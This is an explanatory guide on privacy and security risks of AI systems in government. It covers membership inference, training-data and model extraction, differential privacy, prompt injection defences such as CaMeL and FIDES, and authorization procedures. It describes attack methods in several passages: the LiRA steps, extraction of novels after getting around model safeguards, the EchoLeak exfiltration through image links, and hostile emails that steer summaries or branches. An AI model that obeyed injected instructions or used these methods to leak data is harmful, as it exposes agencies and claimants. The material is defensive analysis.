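An attacker who uses membership inference already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The answer alone can be sensitive, as in Vassilev and colleagues' example of a medical study of patients with a rare disease. If the benefits agency had fine-tuned a model only on letters from fraud investigations, a match would reveal that the agency had investigated the writer.

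The attack uses the model's loss, which is usually lower on text the model has trained on. In early versions, the attacker guessed that a record was in the training data if its loss fell below a fixed threshold. This wrongly flags form letters and other predictable text, on which any model has a low loss. A stronger method, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), corrects for this by estimating what the loss would be if the model had never seen the record. The attacker:

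1. trains many reference models on random parts of similar data, so that some see the record and others do not
2. measures each reference model's loss on the record
3. measures the target model's loss on the record
4. calculates which group of reference models the target resembles more.

The result is a ratio:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the record) ÷ p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the reference models trained on a letter have an average loss of 2.2 on it, the others average 2.9, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.2. The target's loss is 2.1. If the losses follow normal distributions, Λ is about 2,600, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on the letter.

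Even this attack works poorly on language models that see each example only once, as is common in the first, large-scale stage of training. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured how often the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, where guessing would score 50%. Under typical training conditions, the attack never reached 70%, and it scored only 55% against the largest model. Repetition helped the attack, which scored 62% against a 44-million-parameter model after one pass over its training data, but 74% after two passes over half as much data.

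Fine-tuned models do much worse. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model fine-tuned on 10,000 short news passages. The attack compares the fine-tuned model with the original, using only the words that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. Fine-tuning has usually raised the probability of the correct word even for these failed predictions, if they occur in passages from the fine-tuning data.

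| How they fine-tuned Llama-2 | Training passages found with 1% false positives | Training passages found with 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting all the weights | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The false-positive rate is the share of outside passages that the attack wrongly flags. LoRA gave much better protection, although Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration. Their attack also needs the original model and the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each word. The benefits agency could make the attack harder by having the assistant return only text.

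Most of an attack's matches can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is low, if few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests a million letters, of which the agency used 10,000. At the LoRA rates for 1% false positives, the attack finds 1,760 of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 9,900 others, so only 15% of its matches are correct. If the agency had adjusted all the weights, about 91% of the matches from an attack with 0.1% false positives would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision for LiRA when training records are rare among the candidates and developers have used standard methods to prevent overfitting. Those methods did not reduce accuracy in the paper's tests, so an agency should use them, but they do not guarantee protection.

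### Rebuilding a record the attacker does not have

In reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the content of a record. The earliest attacks of this kind used published statistics. For example, suppose an office reports that ten households received an average of $1,200, and a month later that the nine still enrolled received an average of $1,150. If the other payments did not change, anyone can calculate that the household that left had received $1,650:

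10 × 1,200 − 9 × 1,150 = 1,650

Real attacks combine many such figures. The Census Bureau studied the risk to its own data, and the results led it to use differential privacy for the 2020 census.

Model inversion applies a similar idea to a trained classifier. The attacker picks one of the classifier's labels, such as a person's name in a face recognition system, starts with a blank or random image, and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in that label. The result looks like a typical example of the label and does not exactly match any training photo. It can still be harmful if all the photos with that label show the same person.

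Researchers have recovered actual training examples from simple neural networks, but under conditions that Vassilev and colleagues describe as hard to meet. One attack required the attacker to already know every other training record, and another required access to the model's weights, which is one more reason to protect the weights.

### Getting a language model to repeat its training data

Extraction is simpler with a language model, because it produces text. The attacker gives the model the start of a document, asks it to continue and compares the output with the original. An attacker without the original can collect many outputs and use membership inference to pick out the ones most likely to have been in the training data.

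Short matches between a model's output and its training data are weak evidence of memorization, because a model can produce a common phrase without having memorized it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the field's usual minimum match length as 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a stricter minimum of 100 words. In August and September 2025, they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked for more. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but the other two models complied. Most of their experiments with 11 copyrighted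 books recovered 10% or less of the text.

Newer models have since replaced all four. The results are also weak evidence about a claimant's letter, because a famous novel probably appears many times in training data and a letter may appear once. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) provides a closer comparison, using GPT-J-6B, an older open model. Researchers sent it 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, and its replies included 374 different addresses from real Enron emails in its training data. They checked each address against that data, because models also generate fake addresses that look real.

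Fine-tuning can bring out text that a model memorized earlier, but researchers disagree about how much. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that three leading models, after fine-tuning on novels, reproduced text from other books, up to 85–90% of a book by the paper's main measure. Cooper argues that this measure is invalid because it counts matches as short as five words, pools 100 attempts for each excerpt, and relies on prompts with detailed plot summaries that may give away the wording. But Cooper accepts that the longest passages, at hundreds of words, were genuine. The benefits agency should therefore repeat its extraction tests after fine-tuning, even if the vendor's original model passed them.

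A good result on membership inference does not replace these tests. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. None was practical to extract. An attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of recovering even the easiest one.

Attackers who can poison the training data may do better. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned examples could help an attacker extract someone else's record, with success rates of up to 100% in language models. Someone who sent misleading letters to the benefits agency might therefore cause the assistant to reveal another claimant's details.

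### Copying the model itself

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and uses its answers to build a copy. The forgery checker from the evasion example would be easy to copy if it returned its score, a weighted sum of 1,000 pixels. An attacker could submit an image with one white pixel and 999 black ones, and the score would be the white pixel's weight. Doing this for each of the 1,000 pixels would give the attacker the whole model.

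Large neural networks are much harder to copy. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that queries cannot produce an exact copy, and that even building a model that behaves identically can take an impractical amount of computation. An attacker may settle for a model that performs about as well, or for part of the original. Researchers have recovered one layer of commercial language models through queries alone. An attacker can also use a copy as the substitute model in an evasion attack.

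Rate limits slow this down. If each account can send 100 images a day, copying the forgery checker takes ten days with one account, or one day with ten accounts. Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both rate limits and attempts to detect suspicious queries.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let M be a training method that includes some randomness, D a dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one record. The method is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

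P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance of a larger leak, and developers usually make it tiny.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". If the record was there, the probability of ending up in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

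true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table shows the limit for an attack with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, when δ is negligible.

| ε | Largest share of training records the attack can find |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

With ε = 1, no attack could come close to the 98.1% that Ilić and colleagues achieved against a model without this protection. With ε = 8, the formula guarantees nothing, and the swapped version of the definition gives a limit of 99.97%, which is too high to be useful in practice. An official who hears only that a model "uses differential privacy" should therefore ask for the value of ε.

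The official should also ask what counts as one record. If each letter is a record with ε = 1, a claimant who sent five letters gets a weaker guarantee of ε = 5, because the ε for a group of records is the per-record ε times the number of records. The agency could treat all of a claimant's letters as one record, but it would then have to add more noise to keep the same ε.

Developers usually apply differential privacy by capping each record's influence on every training step and then adding random noise, which lowers accuracy. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The benefits agency would probably lose less accuracy, because it could start with an ordinary public model and add noise only while fine-tuning on its letters.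 It would still need to measure the drop in accuracy on its own work.

Because of this drawback, many organizations choose a large ε. The 2020 census used 19.61, for which e^ε is about 330 million. A model or dataset with a large ε may leak far less than the formula allows, because the formula describes the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing how much actually leaks.

Testers can test for memorization by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data. The benefits agency could add 20 fictional letters, each with a random nine-digit account number, and then try to make the model complete the numbers. A correct number would be clear evidence of memorization even though it is much shorter than 37 words, because a random guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right. If none of the 20 leaked, the leak rate for similar letters could still be as high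 as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Differential privacy also does not prevent model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. It does little to hide facts about a whole dataset, such as the share of records from one region, which attackers can seek through property inference. Al Mamun and colleagues found that it stopped their poisoning attack, but they describe a second attack that got past it. A correct guarantee covers every attack on a single record, so before dismissing the method an agency should check what ε the second attack defeated and whether the secret appeared in more than one record.

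### Which controls apply?

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What the benefits agency could do | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-19(6) (differential privacy) | No | Add noise during fine-tuning | The model's own design; facts that many letters share |
| SC-7(10) (preventing exfiltration) | No | Try to extract planted letters before each release | Anything the tests do not look for |
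| AC-23 (data mining protection) | No | Limit each user's queries and flag systematic ones | Data that an attacker collects slowly or through several accounts |
| AU-13 (monitoring for information disclosure) | No | Search public websites for the planted account numbers | Anything that leaks before a search finds it, or that nobody posts |
| SC-28 (protection of stored information) | Yes | Encrypt the letters and the weights | Anything the model reveals in its answers |

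Only one of these controls is in the moderate baseline, and it doesn't address the model's answers. Rate limits fit best under AC-23 because NIST already suggests limiting the number and frequency of database queries in its discussion of that control.

SI-19(6), "Differential Privacy", is weaker than its name suggests. It requires an organization to add random noise to results to protect personal information, but it doesn't set a value for ε or require the organization to specify one. An agency could choose ε = 20, which gives a weak privacy guarantee, and still pass an assessment. The security plan should therefore state ε, δ and what counts as one record.

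The two main sets of AI guidance differ on these controls. NIST's January outline has a full entry for SC-7(10) and lists SI-19(6) and SC-28 as candidates, but omits AC-23 and AU-13. The Defense Department's guide lists AC-23, AU-13 and SC-28, but omits SC-7(10) and SI-19(6). An agency that relied on either document alone would miss two of the five controls, though defense programs get SC-7(10) from the CNSS baselines.

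Both documents also include SI-12(2), which calls for using less personal information in training. If the benefits agency replaced names and account numbers with invented ones before fine-tuning, the model could not memorize the real ones. This requires fewer resources than differential privacy, but other details in a letter may still identify its writer.

### Are weights classified if the training data was?

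A program should normally handle a model's weights at the level of the most sensitive data used to train them, because language models can repeat their training text and no test can show that a particular model never will. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classified information, when someone restates classified information or generates it in a new form, the new material takes the markings of its source. Weights that can reproduce a secret report arguably contain the report in a new form, and so would take its markings.

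The Defense Department's AI guide gives no rule for the classification level of a model's weights, because DoD chose not to cover differences between classification levels. The one exception is a note that systems for Sensitive Compartmented Information, which is intelligence with special access rules, must follow existing policies. The guide does tell programs to follow NSA's manual on destroying storage devices when they dispose of weights.

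For most secrets, differential privacy is a weak argument for releasing a model's weights at a lower classification level. Its guarantee covers one record at a time, but the location of a base might appear in hundreds of reports. Only an official with the authority to classify or declassify the information should approve a lower level.

Unclassified data can also produce classified weights. Under Executive Order 13526, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if it reveals something that meets the standard for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Suppose the satellite labeling office trains its model mostly on public photos of one region. Someone could query the model with photos from many places and notice that it is unusually accurate for that region, which might reveal where planners are working. DoD wants the people who build AI systems to discuss such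 risks with data owners and classification authorities before training, because separating the data afterward may require retraining the model.

### Looking files up instead of training on them

Training a model on sensitive data makes it hard to give people different levels of access to that data. Suppose an intelligence office has reports from two programs, and most analysts are cleared for only one. If the office trains a single model on both sets of reports, every user might be able to extract text from either. The office would have to limit the model to analysts cleared for both programs or train a separate model for each.

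With retrieval, the office can use a model that has never trained on the reports. When an analyst asks a question, the search software checks that analyst's permissions and copies only permitted passages into the prompt, so the model cannot repeat the others. If an analyst leaves a program, the office can remove their permission the same day. Deleting a report is also simple, whereas reliably removing its influence from trained weights requires retraining the model without it. The whole system still has to meet the rules for the most sensitive report it handles, including any CNSS overlay for classified information.

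This only works if the search software enforces each user's permissions. If the search runs under one account that can open everything, and the only safeguard is an instruction in the prompt, a user may be able to get the model to reveal a forbidden passage. Vassilev and colleagues note that people can often get retrieved documents word for word by asking. That is harmless when the user already has permission to open the document. The office must also protect saved conversations and temporary copies, which could expose one analyst's passages to another.

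Retrieval carries two risks even when permissions are enforced. Hidden instructions in a retrieved document could make the model send other passages to an outsider. An answer that combines several permitted reports could also be more sensitive than any one of them. The office may therefore need a person to review summaries before they leave the network.

Training is still useful for teaching a model a format or a tone. The benefits agency could fine-tune its assistant on invented letters with approved replies, and let it retrieve the real case files when an employee needs them. Anyone who extracted the fine-tuning data would get only details about fictional claimants.

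## Can access and information-flow controls contain prompt injection?

Access and information-flow controls can keep a hijacked assistant from sending an agency's files to an attacker, even if the model obeys the attacker's instructions. They work best when ordinary software, not the model, decides which actions go ahead. But they cannot ensure that the model's answers are true, and in published tests the strictest designs left many routine office tasks unfinished.

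### One stream of text

If a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into a database command, someone who enters code instead of a name may be able to read or change the records. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Developers can prevent it with parameterized queries, which keep the command separate from the surname. The database then treats whatever the person enters as a name, even if it contains code.

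A language model does not separate instructions from data. The document assistant's prompt contains the agency's standing instructions, an employee's question and the text of a claimant's email. The model processes all of it the same way, by predicting the next token. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to ignore instructions inside them. This makes attacks harder but does not rule them out, because the model processes the markers as text too, and training only lowers the chance that it will follow the email's instructions.

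In its January outline, NIST nevertheless suggests checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified", under SI-3(8), detecting unauthorized commands. This is reasonable advice for predictive AI, which the outline covers, because a field in a resume could contain a command aimed at the database behind the model. It would be a poor guide for language models, because an injected instruction can be ordinary English that a claimant's real lawyer might write, such as "Please attach the full file so that we can check it".

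In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which argues against the comparison. He writes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to misuse its privileges. He advises developers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards outside the model, and to avoid language models where an organization can't tolerate the remaining risk.

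### How often do attacks work?

In January 2025 the company Aim Security reported a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that searches an organization's email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that a single email from outside could make Copilot leak internal data without anyone clicking a link. When an employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the hostile email along with internal material, then put some of that material in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

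The attack got past a filter for hostile prompts, a filter for links and a list of approved web domains. Microsoft fixed the flaw by May 2025 and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral map the attack's steps to controls that include SI-10, AC-6, AC-4 and SC-7, all in the moderate baseline. A system could have all four and still be vulnerable if nobody had applied them to images in the assistant's answers. The attack did not need Copilot to send email, so data could still leak after removing the document assistant's mail tool.

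CAISI, NIST's AI center, has measured how much attackers gain by adapting to a particular model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

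Repeated attempts also raised the average attack success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. A vendor's result from a single try at a known attack can therefore greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, mostly from 2025. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with the 81%, because they include every failed attempt, not just the best attack. Participants also knew more about the agent's task than a stranger usually would. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks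 that worked against the more robust models were particularly likely to work against weaker ones.

Even 0.5% is high for a system that reads mail all day. At that rate, someone who sent 200 different hostile emails could expect about one to work. Stronger attacks succeed more often. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against that model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred.

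The competition has continued, with rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, as its most robust yet on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. That compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, so an agency would also need the attack success rate, measured with attacks written for the new model.

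### What the existing controls can do

**Least privilege (AC-6)** limits the damage, but permissions usually belong to an account and don't change based on what the assistant has just read. If the document assistant needs case files for one task and outgoing mail for another, its account always has access to both, and an attacker can use a hostile email to make the assistant mail out case files.

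David C recommends a stricter rule from an online discussion, that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, the assistant could do only what the agency would let the stranger do, such as look up a published leaflet.

A computer-checked proof now supports withdrawing access in this way. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) compared an agent with a hypothetical copy that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. Suppose software removes every tool that hostile text could call as soon as the agent first reads such text, and never restores them. Dongol proved that the agent then leaks nothing to an outsider that the copy would not also disclose. The proof assumes that the plan is fixed in advance and that each hostile instruction triggers one tool call, and it doesn't cover attackers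 who learn from the timing of messages. This restriction would also prevent the document assistant from replying to an email after reading it.

**Information flow enforcement (AC-4)** is a better fit, because it controls where information may go instead of removing a tool. The organization defines its own flow policies. The benefits agency could require that text from outside email never determine who receives a message, and that a message go only to people entitled to read everything in it. NIST's outline does not include AC-4 among its 11 worked entries or its 48 further candidates, possibly because predictive models rarely send anything.

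How well **human approval** works depends on what the employee approves. In Dongol's example, an approval lets an agent use its mail tool once. A hostile instruction can make the agent use that approval to send a different message before it sends the one the employee saw. Limiting the approval to the exact text and recipient prevents this.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Attackers can also hide what they have done. In the competition, most attacks had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to count as successful. The approval screen should therefore show the real recipient and attachments, taken from the mail software rather than the model's description.

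**Output filtering (SI-15)**, which is not in the moderate baseline, can catch obvious leaks, such as an account number in a reply to the wrong person. But a hijacked model could get the number past the filter by writing it out in words. Such filters tend to fail against attackers who adapt, so the agency should use one only as an extra check.

### Taking the decision away from the model

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six ways to build agents that follow it.

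| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, because results never reach the model |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a short answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that one document |
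| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Put false information in the second model's answers |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Change data that the program passes on |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the steps before the removal |

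CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is an example of the fifth pattern and includes the fourth. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it. The interpreter checks those tags against the organization's policies before every tool call.

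Suppose an employee tells the assistant to send a claimant the leaflet she asked for. The plan would be to open her email, have the quarantined model pick a leaflet, and send it to the address in her record. Instructions in the email might change which leaflet she gets, but they can't add a step that opens someone else's file.

CaMeL checks each email, which makes it more precise than a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, a hijacked model can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

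FIDES, from Microsoft, also plans with one model and reads with another, but it chooses its actions one at a time. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels: whether it is trusted, and who may read it. If the agent computes z from x and y, then z is trusted only if both x and y are, and

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

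A document drawn from two files is therefore open only to people who may read both. The software then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data d to a group of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(d)

FIDES keeps untrusted text in sealed variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading. If the planning model opens a variable, its whole context becomes untrusted and the first rule blocks later actions. The planning model can also query the quarantined model and restrict the answer to a limited set. An organization may let the planning model act on a yes or no, since one bit is too little to hold an instruction.

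### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none did once the software enforced the flow rules. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when not under attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with flow rules | FIDES with flow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
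| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Some of this loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures happened because the model was confused about variables, and a better model made fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

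FIDES relies on both its rules and its sealed variables for security. With the rules switched off, 21 attacks still succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening hostile text and continuing to act. The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which actions an agent takes might still infer something from them.

Comparing information-flow controls with an ordinary agent may exaggerate how much they reduce an agent's usefulness. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, accept that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES have reduced task completion by up to 30%. But they note that many real agents ask a person before doing anything consequential, so it is fairer to compare how much each agent can safely do alone. Their successor to FIDES, Prudentia, gives the planning model the rules so that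 it can plan around them. Using o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action. Flow rules could therefore save work for an agency whose employees would otherwise approve every such action.

Other 2026 designs extend CaMeL or the same basic idea:

- **CaMeLoT** checks a whole plan before it runs. If the agency required approval before the assistant sent any case file, the software could reject a plan with no approval step and tell the model what to fix. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that the check will sometimes reject a safe plan.
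- *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to data from one request to the next, so text that was untrusted on Monday is still untrusted on Tuesday.
- **CaMeL-NOVA** adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

### Tracing the document assistant

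Before the benefits agency can apply flow rules to the document assistant, it has to label its information, which includes personnel records as well as claims.

| Information | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a claimant | No | The claimant and caseworkers |
| Status and address in the claimant's record | Yes | The claimant and caseworkers |
| Personnel files | Yes | Personnel staff |
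| Published leaflets | Yes | Anyone |

The agency then adopts two conditions for outgoing mail. First, untrusted text must not influence the decision to send a message or the choice of recipient. Second, every recipient must be allowed to read everything in the message. The body may still contain text that the quarantined model wrote after reading an email.

| Event | Does the message go out? | Reason |
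|---|---|---|
| An employee asks the assistant to send a claimant the status of her claim | Yes | The request is trusted, and she may read her own record |
| An employee asks for a summary of a claimant's email, to go to his caseworker | Yes | The planning model never reads the email |
| The planning model opens a hostile email, then tries to send a manager's personnel file to an outside address | No | It fails both conditions |
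| An employee mistakenly asks the assistant to attach a personnel file to a claimant's reply | No | The claimant may not read the file |
| A claimant's email asks the agency to copy the reply to her new lawyer | No | The address came from untrusted text, and the lawyer is not yet an approved reader |
| A claimant's email asks for three unrelated things, and the planning model opens it to work out what to do | No | Untrusted text influenced the decision to reply |

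The last two requests are legitimate, but the assistant can no longer handle them alone. There would also be a problem if an employee received benefits. A letter that drew on both the claim and the personnel file would have no permitted readers, because the two files have no permitted readers in common. Someone with authority over both files would have to approve the letter.

The agency can recover some of the lost work. The quarantined model could sort each email into one of 12 standard topics, and the assistant could send the standard answer. A hostile email could then cause the assistant to send the wrong answer but could not give it new instructions. For complicated emails, an employee could read the message and mark it as trusted, as Prudentia allows. Kolluri and colleagues point out that one such endorsement could replace ten separate approvals for a list of ten tasks. But the employee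 must be able to see everything the model will read, including any text the sender has hidden.

### What a hostile email can still do

Flow rules do not ensure that a summary is accurate. Suppose an email contains a hidden line telling the reading model to report that the claimant has supplied proof of income. The rules would still allow the false summary to reach the right caseworker. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an email that causes an empty summary. The agency could also require the body of every message to be trusted, but the assistant could then no longer pass on summaries of outside mail. It is more practical to have caseworkers check the original email before they change a payment.

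Short answers can also do harm. If the plan includes the question "Does the claimant want to withdraw the claim?", a false yes could stop someone's benefits. The email would have steered the assistant down a branch already in the plan without adding a new action, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In their tests of computer-use agents, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement could redirect the agent to an attacker's website. The agency should judge each branch by the damage it could do, and leave withdrawals to an employee.

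The rules fail if the labels are wrong. For example, the agency might label everything in its file store as trusted, even though the case files contain years of letters from the public. An attacker could then send a letter that staff file and the assistant later retrieves as trusted text. Scanned letters and attachments need the same label as the email they arrived with.

These designs also treat the person making the request as trusted, so they do little to stop an employee from using the assistant to misuse files the employee is already authorized to open.

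### Putting the rules in a security plan

British government guidance already points developers toward these designs through David C's post, which links to the papers on CaMeL and the six patterns. NIST's January outline mentions neither, and NIST has not yet published its planned overlay for agents. The benefits agency can use the idea now by writing its labels and two conditions into the security plan as its AC-4 policy.

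An assessor could then test the policy without devising a successful prompt injection. In a test copy of the system, the assessor would replace the planning model with a short program that opens an outside email and then always tries to send a personnel file to an outside address. If the message gets out, the protection depended on the model not trying to send it. If the software blocks every attempt, the assessor has evidence that the rule would hold for that action even if an attacker fully controlled the model.

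## How does an authorizing official decide on an AI system?

An authorizing official approves a whole system, and evidence about the model is one part of what the official reviews. If the model reads text from strangers, the official will almost always have to accept a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, so the decision depends heavily on the conditions attached to the authorization to operate (ATO). The Defense Department has a written procedure for adding a model to the authorization package. Civilian agencies that rent a model usually start from FedRAMP (the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program), which vets cloud services for the whole government.

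### The Defense Department's path

Under the department's AI guide, the infrastructure that hosts a model needs an ATO, but the model does not. The model goes through a separate review called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology below the level of a full system. The model's team adds the results to the infrastructure's package, which then goes to the assessor and the official as usual.

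The table lists the main evidence that DoD wants about the model, with examples of what the satellite labeling office might supply.

| Evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The vendor's name and the hash of the weights it delivered |
| Training background | The photo collections used, with their dates and regions |
| Scan results | A report on known flaws in the model's software libraries |
| Security test results | The share of hospitals mislabeled after testers alter images of their roofs |
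| Software bill of materials | Every library in the model's software, with its version |
| Change records | What the vendor changed since the last version, and who approved it |

DoD acknowledges that no single standard defines how much evidence is enough. It advises the model's team to agree with the official on what evidence is needed at each stage before the model moves to the next. The labeling office might agree, for example, that a model can leave development only if it mislabels no more than 2% of the altered hospitals. If the team waits until the end to ask, the official may receive a test result with no agreed standard to judge it by.

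When scans of the infrastructure find serious flaws, administrators fix them and the team retests the model, because changes to the servers can affect how the model runs. If administrators can't fix the flaws before deployment, the official can refuse authorization, or authorize the system and justify that decision in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). A system that skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence can receive only an authorization to operate (ATO) with conditions.

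Adding a model to an approved system usually requires no new authorization. The team still has to complete the Assess Only review and scan the model, and the official makes the final decision. But DoD expects a new authorization if the system's risk changes. If the labeling office installed a newer version trained on similar photos, adding new evidence to the existing package would probably be enough. If the new version also accepted photos from the public, strangers could attack it directly, and the official should reopen the decision.

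The team that wants the new model will often be the first to judge whether the risk has changed, and it has an interest in finding no change. The official can reduce this problem by listing in the original ATO the changes that trigger a review, such as a new source of input, a new tool or a new vendor.

### The civilian path

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization" to avoid confusion with an agency's own ATO, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Classes B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. Class A is a new entry level for providers that plan to move up.

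In its June rules for agencies, FedRAMP (2026) still requires each agency to complete an ATO for any system that uses a certified service and to configure the service securely. The agency can inherit many of the provider's controls, such as data center guards and server patches, but it must decide for itself which files the model may search and which tools the model may use.

One of the June rules could make AI systems harder to assess. An agency may not require more information from a certified provider than FedRAMP does, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This spares providers from answering a different questionnaire for every agency. But an official who wants to know which backdoor scanner a vendor used may need approval from the agency's head or a delegate to require an answer. The benefits agency would have a good case, because its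 assistant reads mail from strangers and can open personal records. The rule limits only what the agency can require from the provider, so the agency can still run its own tests with hostile emails.

FedRAMP has paid more attention to getting AI services approved quickly than to attacks on models. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for chat services that wanted priority:

- business features such as single sign-on and role-based access
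- a guarantee that information from training on a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers
- availability through GSA's main purchasing program
- readiness to meet the requirements of FedRAMP's faster process, called 20x, within two months.

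None of these criteria addresses prompt injection, poisoning or evasion. The second would help keep one agency's letters from reaching another customer, but it would not stop an employee from extracting a letter that only a colleague may read. The criteria only determined which services went first, and each service still had to pass the 20x review. In that review, providers show their security through measured outcomes called Key Security Indicators instead of written descriptions. These outcomes are good evidence of how a provider runs its cloud service, but an official will usually need separate tests of how the model behaves in the agency's own system.

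### Where an overlay enters

An overlay can affect the package at five points. NIST has not yet published its overlays for generative AI and agents, so the examples are based on its January outline for predictive AI.

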